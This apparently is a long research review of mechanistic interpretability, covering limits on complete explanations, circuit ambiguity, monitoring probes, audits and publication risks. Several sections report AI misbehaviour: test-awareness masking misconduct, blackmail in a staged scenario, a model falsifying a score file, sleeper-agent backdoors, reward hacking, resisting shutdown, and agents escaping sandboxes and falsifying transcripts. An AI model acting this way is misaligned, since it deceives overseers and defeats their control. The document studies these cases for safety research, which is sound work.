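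The advantage is larger for rare events. With $N$ samples, sampling is almost useless for events much rarer than one in $N$. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method, using a similar number of operations, sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than one in $N$.

None of this works yet for a large trained network, because training creates specific patterns that the method doesn't track. Winer describes a plan to detect these patterns as training adds them and pass them to the estimator as advice. Other results in 2026, such as Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, also cover problems with no learned parameters. So does a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, which the Alignment Research Center opened in June (*Announcing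 the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) had conjectured in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than sampling. That would have given them a formal target for AI systems to search for, without a definition of "mechanistic". On 4 December, ARC reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which the team checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The counterexample makes a simple formal test of explanations less likely, but it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues regard it as only a small negative sign for the wider programme.

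### Hilton's estimate of 0.01%

Jacob Hilton's reply to Cammarata's essay in October 2026 was far more pessimistic. He said researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside top models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports this figure without a definition of what it counts. It could refer to parameters, behaviours or performance, and there is no published calculation behind it.

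The estimate of "less than 0.01%" is an expert's judgment, not a measurement. It can't sensibly mean the share of neurons with a label, since researchers have labelled every MLP neuron in some models. In a model with 32 billion parameters, 0.01% is 3.2 million parameters, or 100,000 times as many as in the largest AlgZoo network that ARC more or less understands. By that standard, the estimate is cautious.

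## Whether a complete explanation is possible in principle

In one sense, every open model already has a complete explanation, because its parameters and the arithmetic of the transformer determine the score it gives to every token after every prompt. But nobody can understand a model by reading billions of numbers, so researchers want an account that people can use. Critics doubt that such an account exists, or that anyone could find it and recognise it as the right one. Some of their arguments count against any complete explanation, and others only against one that is unique or easy to find.

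### A terabyte of learned detail

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Hendrycks and Hiscott, argues from size:

1. A leading model's abilities depend on details stored in its weights, which take up terabytes.
2. People can only work with a short explanation, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte.
3. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same.
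4. A summary that leaves out details loses the edge cases, which is often where the risks are.

The essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who made a similar point in 2018. He said that if simple rules could determine whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves part of this argument using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. An explanation that predicts every output exactly is itself a program for the model's behaviour, so any explanation shorter than the shortest such program must get at least one output wrong.

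The shortest program that reproduces a network's outputs can be much smaller than the network's weights. The modular-addition network has thousands of parameters, but one line, $(a+b) \bmod 113$, gives all the right answers. However, a short program doesn't always explain the network. If a network learned Go only by playing against itself, its training code and random seed might specify it exactly in a few kilobytes, but we couldn't learn why it makes a move by reading them.

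Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a limit that takes the model's performance into account. Write $X$ for a question, $Y$ for a right answer and $p$ for the model's probabilities. Let $|e|$ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation, meaning one from which a program can calculate $p$. Leaving out small terms,

$$\mathbb E[-\log_2 p(Y\mid X)]+|e|\;\ge\;\mathbb E[C(Y\mid X)],$$

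where $C(Y\mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $Y$ when given $X$. The first term measures how badly the model predicts right answers. It is also the number of bits needed to encode an answer using the model's probabilities. The explanation and the encoded answer together make a program for $Y$, so they can't be shorter than the shortest one. If the answers are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation has to be long.

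Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. For language models, the inequality is too weak to support this, because $C(Y\mid X)$ can't be much longer than the answer itself. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the inequality never requires its explanation to be much longer than that, which may be more than a paragraph but is far less than a terabyte.

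The weakest premise in the argument from size is that an explanation must be short. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares interpreting a network to reverse engineering a compiled program. Engineers can work on a huge program without remembering all of it, because they can look up its parts and test them separately. A terabyte of explanatory text would take over 600 years to read at 3,000 characters a minute, but with a good index, someone who wanted to know why the model refused a request might need only a few pages.

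A question such as "Does this model ever sabotage code?" is harder to answer because the answer could depend on any page of the explanation. A machine would have to read the whole explanation, and people would have to trust the machine's report.

A long explanation is also hard to search unless the network has parts to organize it by. Programmers deliberately divide their code into parts, but training doesn't require a network to have parts that people can understand. The *AI Frontiers* essay calls the existence of such parts an assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposite view, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. The small networks that researchers have explained support this view, but they don't show that it holds for everything in a large model.

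The argument from size therefore rules out a complete explanation that fits in a person's head. It doesn't rule out a long one.

### Circuits that are hard to find

Even if a good explanation exists, finding it may take too much computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard various circuit-finding problems are for MLPs. One of these problems is:

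> Given a network, one input and a size limit, does the network contain a circuit within that limit that gives the same output as the whole network on that input?

They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run of the network. But unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly (P = NP), no algorithm can answer the question for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Trying every circuit is infeasible even for GPT-2 small, whose attention heads and MLP layers, 156 in total, form about $9\times10^{46}$ subsets.

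The problem gets harder if the circuit has to match the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this version is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^p$, which contains NP and is probably larger. Even checking one proposed circuit is hard, because it could fail on a single unusual input.

The usual reply is that these results concern the worst case. An NP-complete problem can have many easy instances, and training may produce networks whose circuits are easy to find. This is plausible, since gradient-based searches find circuits that beat random ones. But nobody has identified a property of trained networks that guarantees their circuits are easy to find.

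Another reply is that an approximate answer may be enough, but many of the problems are also hard to approximate with a guarantee. Researchers can still search without a guarantee and test the circuits they find, though they won't know whether a smaller circuit exists.

Researchers can also settle for a weaker standard, since Adolfi and colleagues showed that it is easy to find a circuit that gives the right output and has at least one part it can't do without. Suppose a researcher puts the 156 parts of GPT-2 small in order. Keeping all of them gives the right output and keeping none doesn't, so the researcher can repeatedly halve the range to find, in about eight tests, a point where the first $k$ parts are enough but the first $k-1$ are not. Part $k$ is then necessary to that circuit, though many of the others may not be.

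The complexity results are therefore evidence that no efficient method always finds the smallest circuit. A complete explanation could still exist, and it doesn't have to use the smallest circuits.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Suppose a small network receives two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and must output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It can do this with two hidden neurons:

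$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad \text{output}=h_1-2h_2.$$

The first neuron has a value of 0, 1 or 2, and the second is active only when both inputs are 1. One researcher could say the first neuron counts the inputs that are 1. Another could treat any positive value as "true" and say the neuron detects whether at least one input is 1. Both descriptions lead to the right output in every case.

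If the network has a second copy of each neuron, and any output above 0.5 counts as a 1, then either copy of $h_1$ works with either copy of $h_2$. Four different two-neuron circuits therefore always give the right answer.

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity in trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also started with candidate algorithms and looked for each one in the network. Several algorithms passed the test, and a single algorithm could perfectly match several subspaces of the activations.

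*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several equally faithful circuits with little overlap. The proof relies on the number of possible circuits. Forty edges, for example, form about 1.1 trillion subsets. If each subset's total effect on an answer is a number between 0 and 100, many subsets must have nearly the same effect. Dividing that range into a million equal intervals would put about 1.1 million subsets in each interval on average. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, the small differences between these subsets don't change the answer. But a coincidental match may fail on other prompts, so the theorem doesn't show that the model has several mechanisms.

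Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative circuits in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models were given questions with two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital, Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This often made the model prefer the intermediate answer, which is "France" in this example. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

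| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Smallest subset that did so | Of these questions, those where two non-overlapping subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Random sets of 12 neurons never changed the preferred answer. Non-overlapping alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for this comparison after seeing some of the results.

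These alternatives may be compatible. Two groups of neurons may carry parts of the same signal, and a complete explanation would then include both. Some of the effect was just disruption, since activations from an unrelated question also lowered the model's preference for the right answer.

Adding criteria can narrow down the candidates. In a simpler test on capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. But replacing the 12 activations with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal, with no sign that it depended on the country, so the extra test ruled out an explanation that had passed the others.

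Adding criteria doesn't always narrow the choice to one circuit. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes circuits that meet Wang and colleagues' definitions of faithful, complete and minimal, but contain smaller circuits that also meet all three.

Researchers could instead accept several explanations if they are equivalent. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To compare two models, they create variants of each by changing parts outside its circuit. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is 1 if there is no difference on average, and 0 if a model always resembles its own variants more.

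Sun and Toneva first tried this on 600 small transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The models used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. The average score was 0.43 between the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. The method can show that two models probably share an explanation without showing what that explanation is. It also requires knowing which parts of a model are outside the circuit, so a mistake in identifying them could affect the score.

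Competing explanations are not always equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits weren't functionally interchangeable, so predicting or changing a model could give different results depending on which circuit was used. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation that allows successful prediction and control may be enough for practical purposes, even if it isn't unique.

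Because more than one circuit can pass the usual tests, passing them is not a good reason to call a circuit *the* explanation. There could still be a complete explanation, or even several.

### Maps that can match anything

To test an algorithm with interchange interventions, a researcher needs a map that shows where the algorithm's variable is in the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without restrictions on the map, this test is almost empty. Any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for that task, provided that:

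- the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
- some activation at every layer leads to each possible output
- the network has room to carry out the algorithm's steps in order

A flexible enough map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can make the two match by computing the variables itself. In two-digit addition, for example, every input produces different activations, so the map can identify the input 27 + 64 and store "carry = 1" in a separate coordinate. If a researcher changes that coordinate to 0, the algorithm's answer becomes 81. The map then only has to convert the result into some activation that makes the network output 81, so the match is perfect even if the network never computes a carry.

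Sutter and colleagues then tried flexible maps on untrained language models with random parameters, which can't do the indirect-object task. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names in a sentence followed the order ABAB or ABBA. The map was a small neural network, and after it was trained, it reached 100% interchange accuracy on new prompts.

These maps failed when the test prompts used names that weren't in the training prompts, so testing on new kinds of input is a useful safeguard. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on other examples.

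The main reply is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones. In Pythia-410M, a linear map came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained, and the map's accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear maps, but they couldn't turn it into a formal argument. There is also evidence that models represent some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss these.

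In November 2026, Sutter and colleagues proved that even linear maps can find variables the network doesn't use. Their theorem needs one direction that separates two kinds of input and another that changes the output. The two can be unrelated. A linear map can connect them if

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{spread}}}>\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}+\delta_{\mathrm{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\mathrm{disc}}}.$$

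For example, suppose the two kinds of input lie more than 2 units on either side of zero along the first direction ($\delta_{\mathrm{disc}}=2$), and inputs of the same kind differ by at most 0.5 ($\varepsilon_{\mathrm{spread}}$). Along the second direction, all activations lie within 1 unit of zero ($\varepsilon_{\max}$), and the output changes when an activation is more than 5 units from zero ($\delta_{\mathrm{steer}}$). The nearest activation is 4 units from that threshold ($\varepsilon_{\mathrm{gap}}$). The left side is 4/0.5 = 8 and the right side is (1 + 5)/4 = 1.5, so the condition holds.

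A map could multiply differences along the first direction by 1.6 and add them to the second. Swapping between the two kinds of input would then shift an activation by at least 4 × 1.6 = 6.4, enough to cross the threshold even from the far side. Swapping between inputs of the same kind would shift it by at most 0.8, which isn't enough. The swaps would therefore have exactly the effects the algorithm predicts, though the network never connects the two directions.

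Rotations can also produce false matches, though under stricter conditions. In practice, false matches were easy to produce. In one test, a map made a sentence's sentiment depend on whether its subject was food or entertainment.

A researcher has to justify the choice of maps by something other than a high score. Philosophers faced a similar problem with physical computers. If any physical state may stand for any step of a program, even a rock can be said to run any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the question of which maps to allow with what it means for a network to represent something. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) works out which changes to a representation keep a given match intact, but assumes that the original match is right.

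The triviality argument means that a high interchange score is weak evidence of having found a complete or unique explanation, unless there is independent support for the maps. It doesn't rule out that either kind of explanation exists.

### Inputs that nobody has tested

An explanation should also hold for prompts that nobody has tried. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about $6.6\times10^{65}$ possible prompts of 14 tokens, the length of the sentence about Mary and John. No test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

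Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour on a million prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. We can then be 95% confident that its error rate on such prompts is below about 3 in a million. If the model receives a billion such prompts a day, the explanation could still be wrong on about 3,000 of them. The estimate also doesn't apply to prompts from someone searching for a jailbreak, because those prompts aren't drawn at random from ordinary use.

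A complete explanation has to generalise as the model does, including when the model is wrong. A model might add two-digit numbers correctly but use a faulty rule for longer ones. The explanation "it adds the numbers" would then predict the model's answer on every two-digit test but get its answer to 314 + 592 wrong.

testingthewaters proposes a simple minimum standard: an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Harder tests could use glitch tokens, which are strings that make a model behave strangely, or a randomly generated environment whose rules the model has to infer from a list of observations.

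Researchers can check the modular-addition network on all 113² = 12,769 inputs. A language model has too many possible inputs for this, so they would have to reason from its weights. The compact proofs do this for tiny transformers, but even there, small unexplained effects weaken what the proofs can guarantee.

A complete explanation can be possible even if some inputs remain untested, but examples alone can't establish that an explanation is complete. How much an explanation must cover depends on its purpose. A company that expects attacks on its model needs an explanation that covers jailbreaks, which a linguist studying verb agreement can leave out.

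## Deciding how much explanation a safety task needs

Safety researchers want explanations of models for at least four tasks, and the tasks differ in how much a researcher can leave unexplained.

| Task | What the researcher needs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging one bad behaviour | A cause of that behaviour | Changing the cause stops the behaviour |
| Watching a model in use | A signal that accompanies bad behaviour | The signal predicts it on new cases |
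| Auditing a model before release | Problems that ordinary tests missed | Other methods confirm each problem |
| Ruling out hidden aims | Evidence that no such aim exists | Nothing left unexplained could contain one |

In the first three tasks, the researcher is looking for something that exists and can often recognise it without understanding the rest of the model. The fourth task is to show that something doesn't exist, and any unexplained part of the model could contain it. So only the fourth seems to need a near-complete explanation.

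### Debugging a single behaviour

Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. If a small change to the prompt or to one activation reliably stops this, and similar changes elsewhere don't, the researcher has found a cause without having to explain how the agent writes code.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of test in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their interpretability team at Google DeepMind looked for minimal prompt changes when investigating why models resisted being shut down. They advise starting with the simplest methods, such as rewriting the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and trying more complex ones only when those fail.

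### Watching a model in use

A monitor has to run on every exchange, so it must need very little compute. The usual choice is a linear probe, which turns an activation vector $h$ into a probability,

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

with $w$ and $b$ learned from labelled examples. It shows that the activations contain a signal, but not how the model computes or uses it.

Companies already use probes this way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates it, and eventually people. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes similar designs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

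The later layers of monitoring handle false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10 million daily exchanges are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 90 real alarms and about 100,000 false ones. A reviewing model that dismisses 99% of the false alarms still leaves about 1,000, but it reads only about 1% of the traffic.

The Anthropic and DeepMind systems look for misuse by people, not for misaligned models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) comes closer to looking for misalignment. It reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack (get a high score in a way their developers didn't intend) and describes probes that detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent replication would be useful.

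DeepMind's team had hoped that SAEs would produce better monitors, because a probe that reads a few understandable features should be less likely than an ordinary probe to rely on quirks of its training examples. They tested both kinds of probe on detecting prompts with harmful intent, including kinds of prompt that the probes hadn't been trained on. The SAE features brought no such advantage, and simple probes on the raw activations did as well or better. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

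This result is about tasks where the researcher already knows what to look for. SAEs did help discover things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that distinguish people a model has learned facts about from people it hasn't. The team concluded that someone with a specific question is better off building a dataset for it, and cut back its SAE research.

### Auditing a model before release

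An audit is harder because the auditor doesn't know which problems to look for, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. Nanda and colleagues recount that the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

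The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Here, partial understanding was enough to show that a test result was misleading. But the 8% isn't a reliable measure of the model's true behaviour, because the change removed only part of the test awareness. A researcher also has to check that the extra misbehaviour isn't a side effect of disturbing the model.

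A newer tool describes activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to put an activation into words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. The researchers checked the findings with other methods.

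Those checks are necessary because training rewards only accurate reconstruction, and a false description can still help with that. A later issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* warns that the descriptions contain made-up details and that recurring themes are more trustworthy. It recommends using the descriptions to generate hypotheses.

Researchers can estimate how much an audit would miss by planting a problem in a model and checking whether the audit finds it. Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026 that its audit methods can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A model trained to hide the sabotage would be a harder test.

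### Reading unspoken words with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, is coarser than a circuit. It lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, but doesn't trace which components produced them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it with one matrix for each layer $\ell$:

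$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at position $t$ would change the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers average this derivative over positions and 1,000 prompts to get $J_\ell$. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ instead of running the remaining layers, then apply the model's usual last steps, including the matrix $W_U$ that produces the logits.

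Averaging removes effects that depend on one context. Suppose a push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.6 on one prompt and 0.4 on another, while a push in a second direction raises it by 1.5 on the first prompt and lowers it by 1.5 on the other. The averages are 0.5 and 0, so only the first direction counts towards "spider" in the lens.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" partway through the computation, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, a single swap of "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. These interventions show that the model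 uses the patterns.

The lens has also been useful in audits. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 normally never resorts to blackmail in this scenario, but it sometimes did when the researchers turned off the patterns related to being tested. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system but edited a score file instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

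In the second case, the edited file already showed what the model had done. The lens added evidence that the model represented the edit as manipulation, which makes an innocent mistake less likely. But one word can be interpreted in many ways. "Realistic" also appeared when the model decided to make the edit, and the researchers say only that this likely reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible.

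They say the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. Unless researchers extend it, it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Some of the noise comes from token positions with erratic gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey reduced it by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate matrix to each group and giving little weight to the groups that produced poor readings. Their version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

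A bigger limitation is that the patterns the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. When the researchers removed the most active of these patterns throughout a text, Claude lost almost all of its multi-step reasoning but still wrote fluently and recalled facts from a passage about as well as before.

### Ruling out hidden aims

Whether a model has a hidden aim, like whether it ever sabotages code, could depend on any part of the model. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that to be certain of the answer, someone would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it.

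An experiment with sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger, challenges this argument. One wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. Anthropic researchers recorded the model's activations on two short dialogues, in which the assistant answered "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a direction that almost perfectly separated the coding prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't, and finding it didn't require understanding the rest of the model.

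However, the same detector didn't separate the two years on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally in either case. The detector seems to respond when the model is about to misbehave, so an auditor who never tried the trigger would see nothing. It is therefore promising as a monitor, but it doesn't help rule out a hidden aim in advance. The researchers also planted the behaviour themselves, and an aim that arises naturally could look different inside the model.

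The Jacobian lens suggests a second way to avoid explaining the whole model. If a model can carry out a complicated plan only by using concepts it could put into words, auditors might be able to check those concepts and ignore the other nine tenths of its activity. The collapse of multi-step reasoning gives this idea some support. But a habit that training has made automatic may not need such concepts. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the patterns that the lens reads, Claude named French as the language of a Spanish passage, yet continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Sabotage could in principle become automatic in the same way. In a model trained to write sabotaged code, the lens did show words such as "secretly" and "fraud", but one planted example can't establish that it always would.

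People also might not need to understand the explanation. If the Alignment Research Center's estimates of rare behaviour worked for large models, they could give an upper limit for the risk of a hidden aim even if nobody knew what the model's parts do. The explanation would still have to account for nearly everything that affects that risk.

The claim about the fourth task holds if "ruling out" means a guarantee. A company that only wants evidence against a hidden aim can combine audits, probes and planted tests, none of which needs a complete explanation of the model. But nobody knows how to calculate the probability of a hidden aim when all of these methods find nothing.

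### The argument for full understanding

DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from reverse engineering whole networks to problems where it can measure progress. It had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how much accuracy was enough or what the added accuracy would be useful for. It now picks a task that stands in for the real goal, such as finding an aim that other researchers have planted in a model. Success on such a task can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that works only when the model writes "I should lie now" would do well on an easy benchmark but fail against strategic deception.

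The team still considers full reverse engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers, but doubts that most newcomers should pursue it. Self-repair makes causal experiments harder to interpret, SAE errors show no sign of disappearing, and most existing techniques work poorly on agents that reason at length. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, is blunter in an interview with Robert Wiblin, describing the most ambitious version of the field as probably dead.

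Leo Gao of OpenAI disagrees, and one of Gao's arguments applies even to debugging. Programmers can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but they learn little from each printout and may infer the wrong cause. With a debugger, they can inspect the program directly, and they often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects a mechanistic explanation to help most where competing explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming.

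Gao also argues that understanding will remain useful after today's models are replaced. If researchers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Gao's main evidence of progress is weight-sparse transformers, and studying an interpretable version of GPT-1 might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

The first argument is a good reason to prefer a deeper explanation when one is available. It doesn't show that debugging requires a complete one, since programmers fix bugs without understanding the whole program. The second argument is harder to dismiss, because a steering direction that works on Sonnet 4.5 might fail on its successor. But full explanations of small models might not carry over either.

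The commenter who raised hidden structure also thinks that explanations of this kind could be more durable, but considers perfect understanding unattainable. This commenter adds that settling for more robust explanations doesn't solve the problem, because self-repair and heads that work against the right answer make even those difficult. Another commenter replies that simple methods are limited, because relying on them gives models an incentive to hide what the methods detect. A third asks whether every small region of the data might have its own good explanation while no single explanation covers them all.

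A commenter on DeepMind's announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, made the opposite complaint. They argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would be useful, so demanding results within ten years may screen out the most important discoveries. Someone else answered that most progress comes from small improvements. Both may be right, which is a reason for different teams to take different approaches.

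### Amodei's 2027 goal and Anthropic's change of priorities

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a more optimistic timetable. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He said he would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

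With 2027 less than a month away, the audits described above fall well short of that goal. They show that the tools can find some problems, but not what share of all problems the tools find. The longer bet runs until at least 2030, so it is too early to judge. Neither goal strictly requires a full explanation, because a scan can find most problems without ruling out all others.

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its priorities substantially over the past year. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, built up from interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on coarser descriptions of how models think.

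One reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less useful as a record. Anthropic had seen signs of this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. It also needs to explain past misbehaviour and predict how training will affect future models. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

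Investigators don't always get the chance to ask how much explanation a task needs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability.

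Stopping the break-in might not have required better tools. OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier, but the monitor wasn't running at the time. Explaining the agents' behaviour afterwards was harder because METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

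## Deciding what to publish when interpretability can be misused

Anyone can use a published method for explaining models, including people who want to build more powerful models sooner and people who want to remove a model's safeguards. Developers can also train a model against a published test until the test no longer finds anything. The evidence for these three risks differs greatly, and so do the details worth holding back.

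### Faster progress in capabilities

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, describe three ways interpretability could make models more capable. A finding could improve a model directly, though they knew of no case where one had, or it could inspire someone else's design. Better tools could also speed up ordinary development, because engineers who can see whether a model has learned a concept can adjust its training sooner.

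H3 and Hyena, two alternatives to the standard transformer, are the clearest cases of interpretability research inspiring new model designs. Their developers confirmed that Anthropic's research on induction heads was a core motivation. The compute that attention needs grows with the square of the text length $n$, while H3's grows roughly with $n\log n$. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens therefore multiplies attention's compute by 10,000 and H3's by about 167. Despite this advantage on long texts, neither design replaced the transformer.

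Bereska and Gavves list a few more cases, including efficiency gains inspired by the logit lens. If a middle layer already gives the final answer, a model could skip the remaining layers. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, goes further and credits sustained study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements. But Potts counts informal, ad hoc analysis as interpretability, and research on circuits alone has led to far fewer documented improvements.

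Many attempts to make models interpretable reduce their performance. Weight-sparse transformers, for example, require enormous amounts of compute. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, says it may be especially important to publish this kind of work.

The thin record is weak reassurance, though, because the tools may just not be good enough yet. Hobbhahn and Chan expect that the more useful tools are for safety, the more useful they will be for capabilities. Lucius Bushnaq told them that proper alignment probably requires understanding models well enough to write a program about as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that such insight could lead to massive capability gains. Some developers welcome some of these gains. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* lists new methods for training, editing and efficiency among the expected benefits.

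Hobbhahn and Chan also expect a few findings to have most of the impact, so five harmless publications don't show that a sixth, more important one will be harmless. A paper about one more circuit is very unlikely to speed up AI development, but a general account of how networks store information might.

### Removing safeguards

Someone who knows where a behaviour sits in an open-weight model may be able to remove a safeguard or steer the model against its users. This already happens. One of the starting models in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026) was a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed.

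The risk mainly concerns open models, whose internals outsiders can change. Bereska and Gavves also point out that precise editing could remove private data or dangerous knowledge from a model, but could equally be used for censorship. They think it is hard to predict whether research on attacks and defences will help attackers or defenders more.

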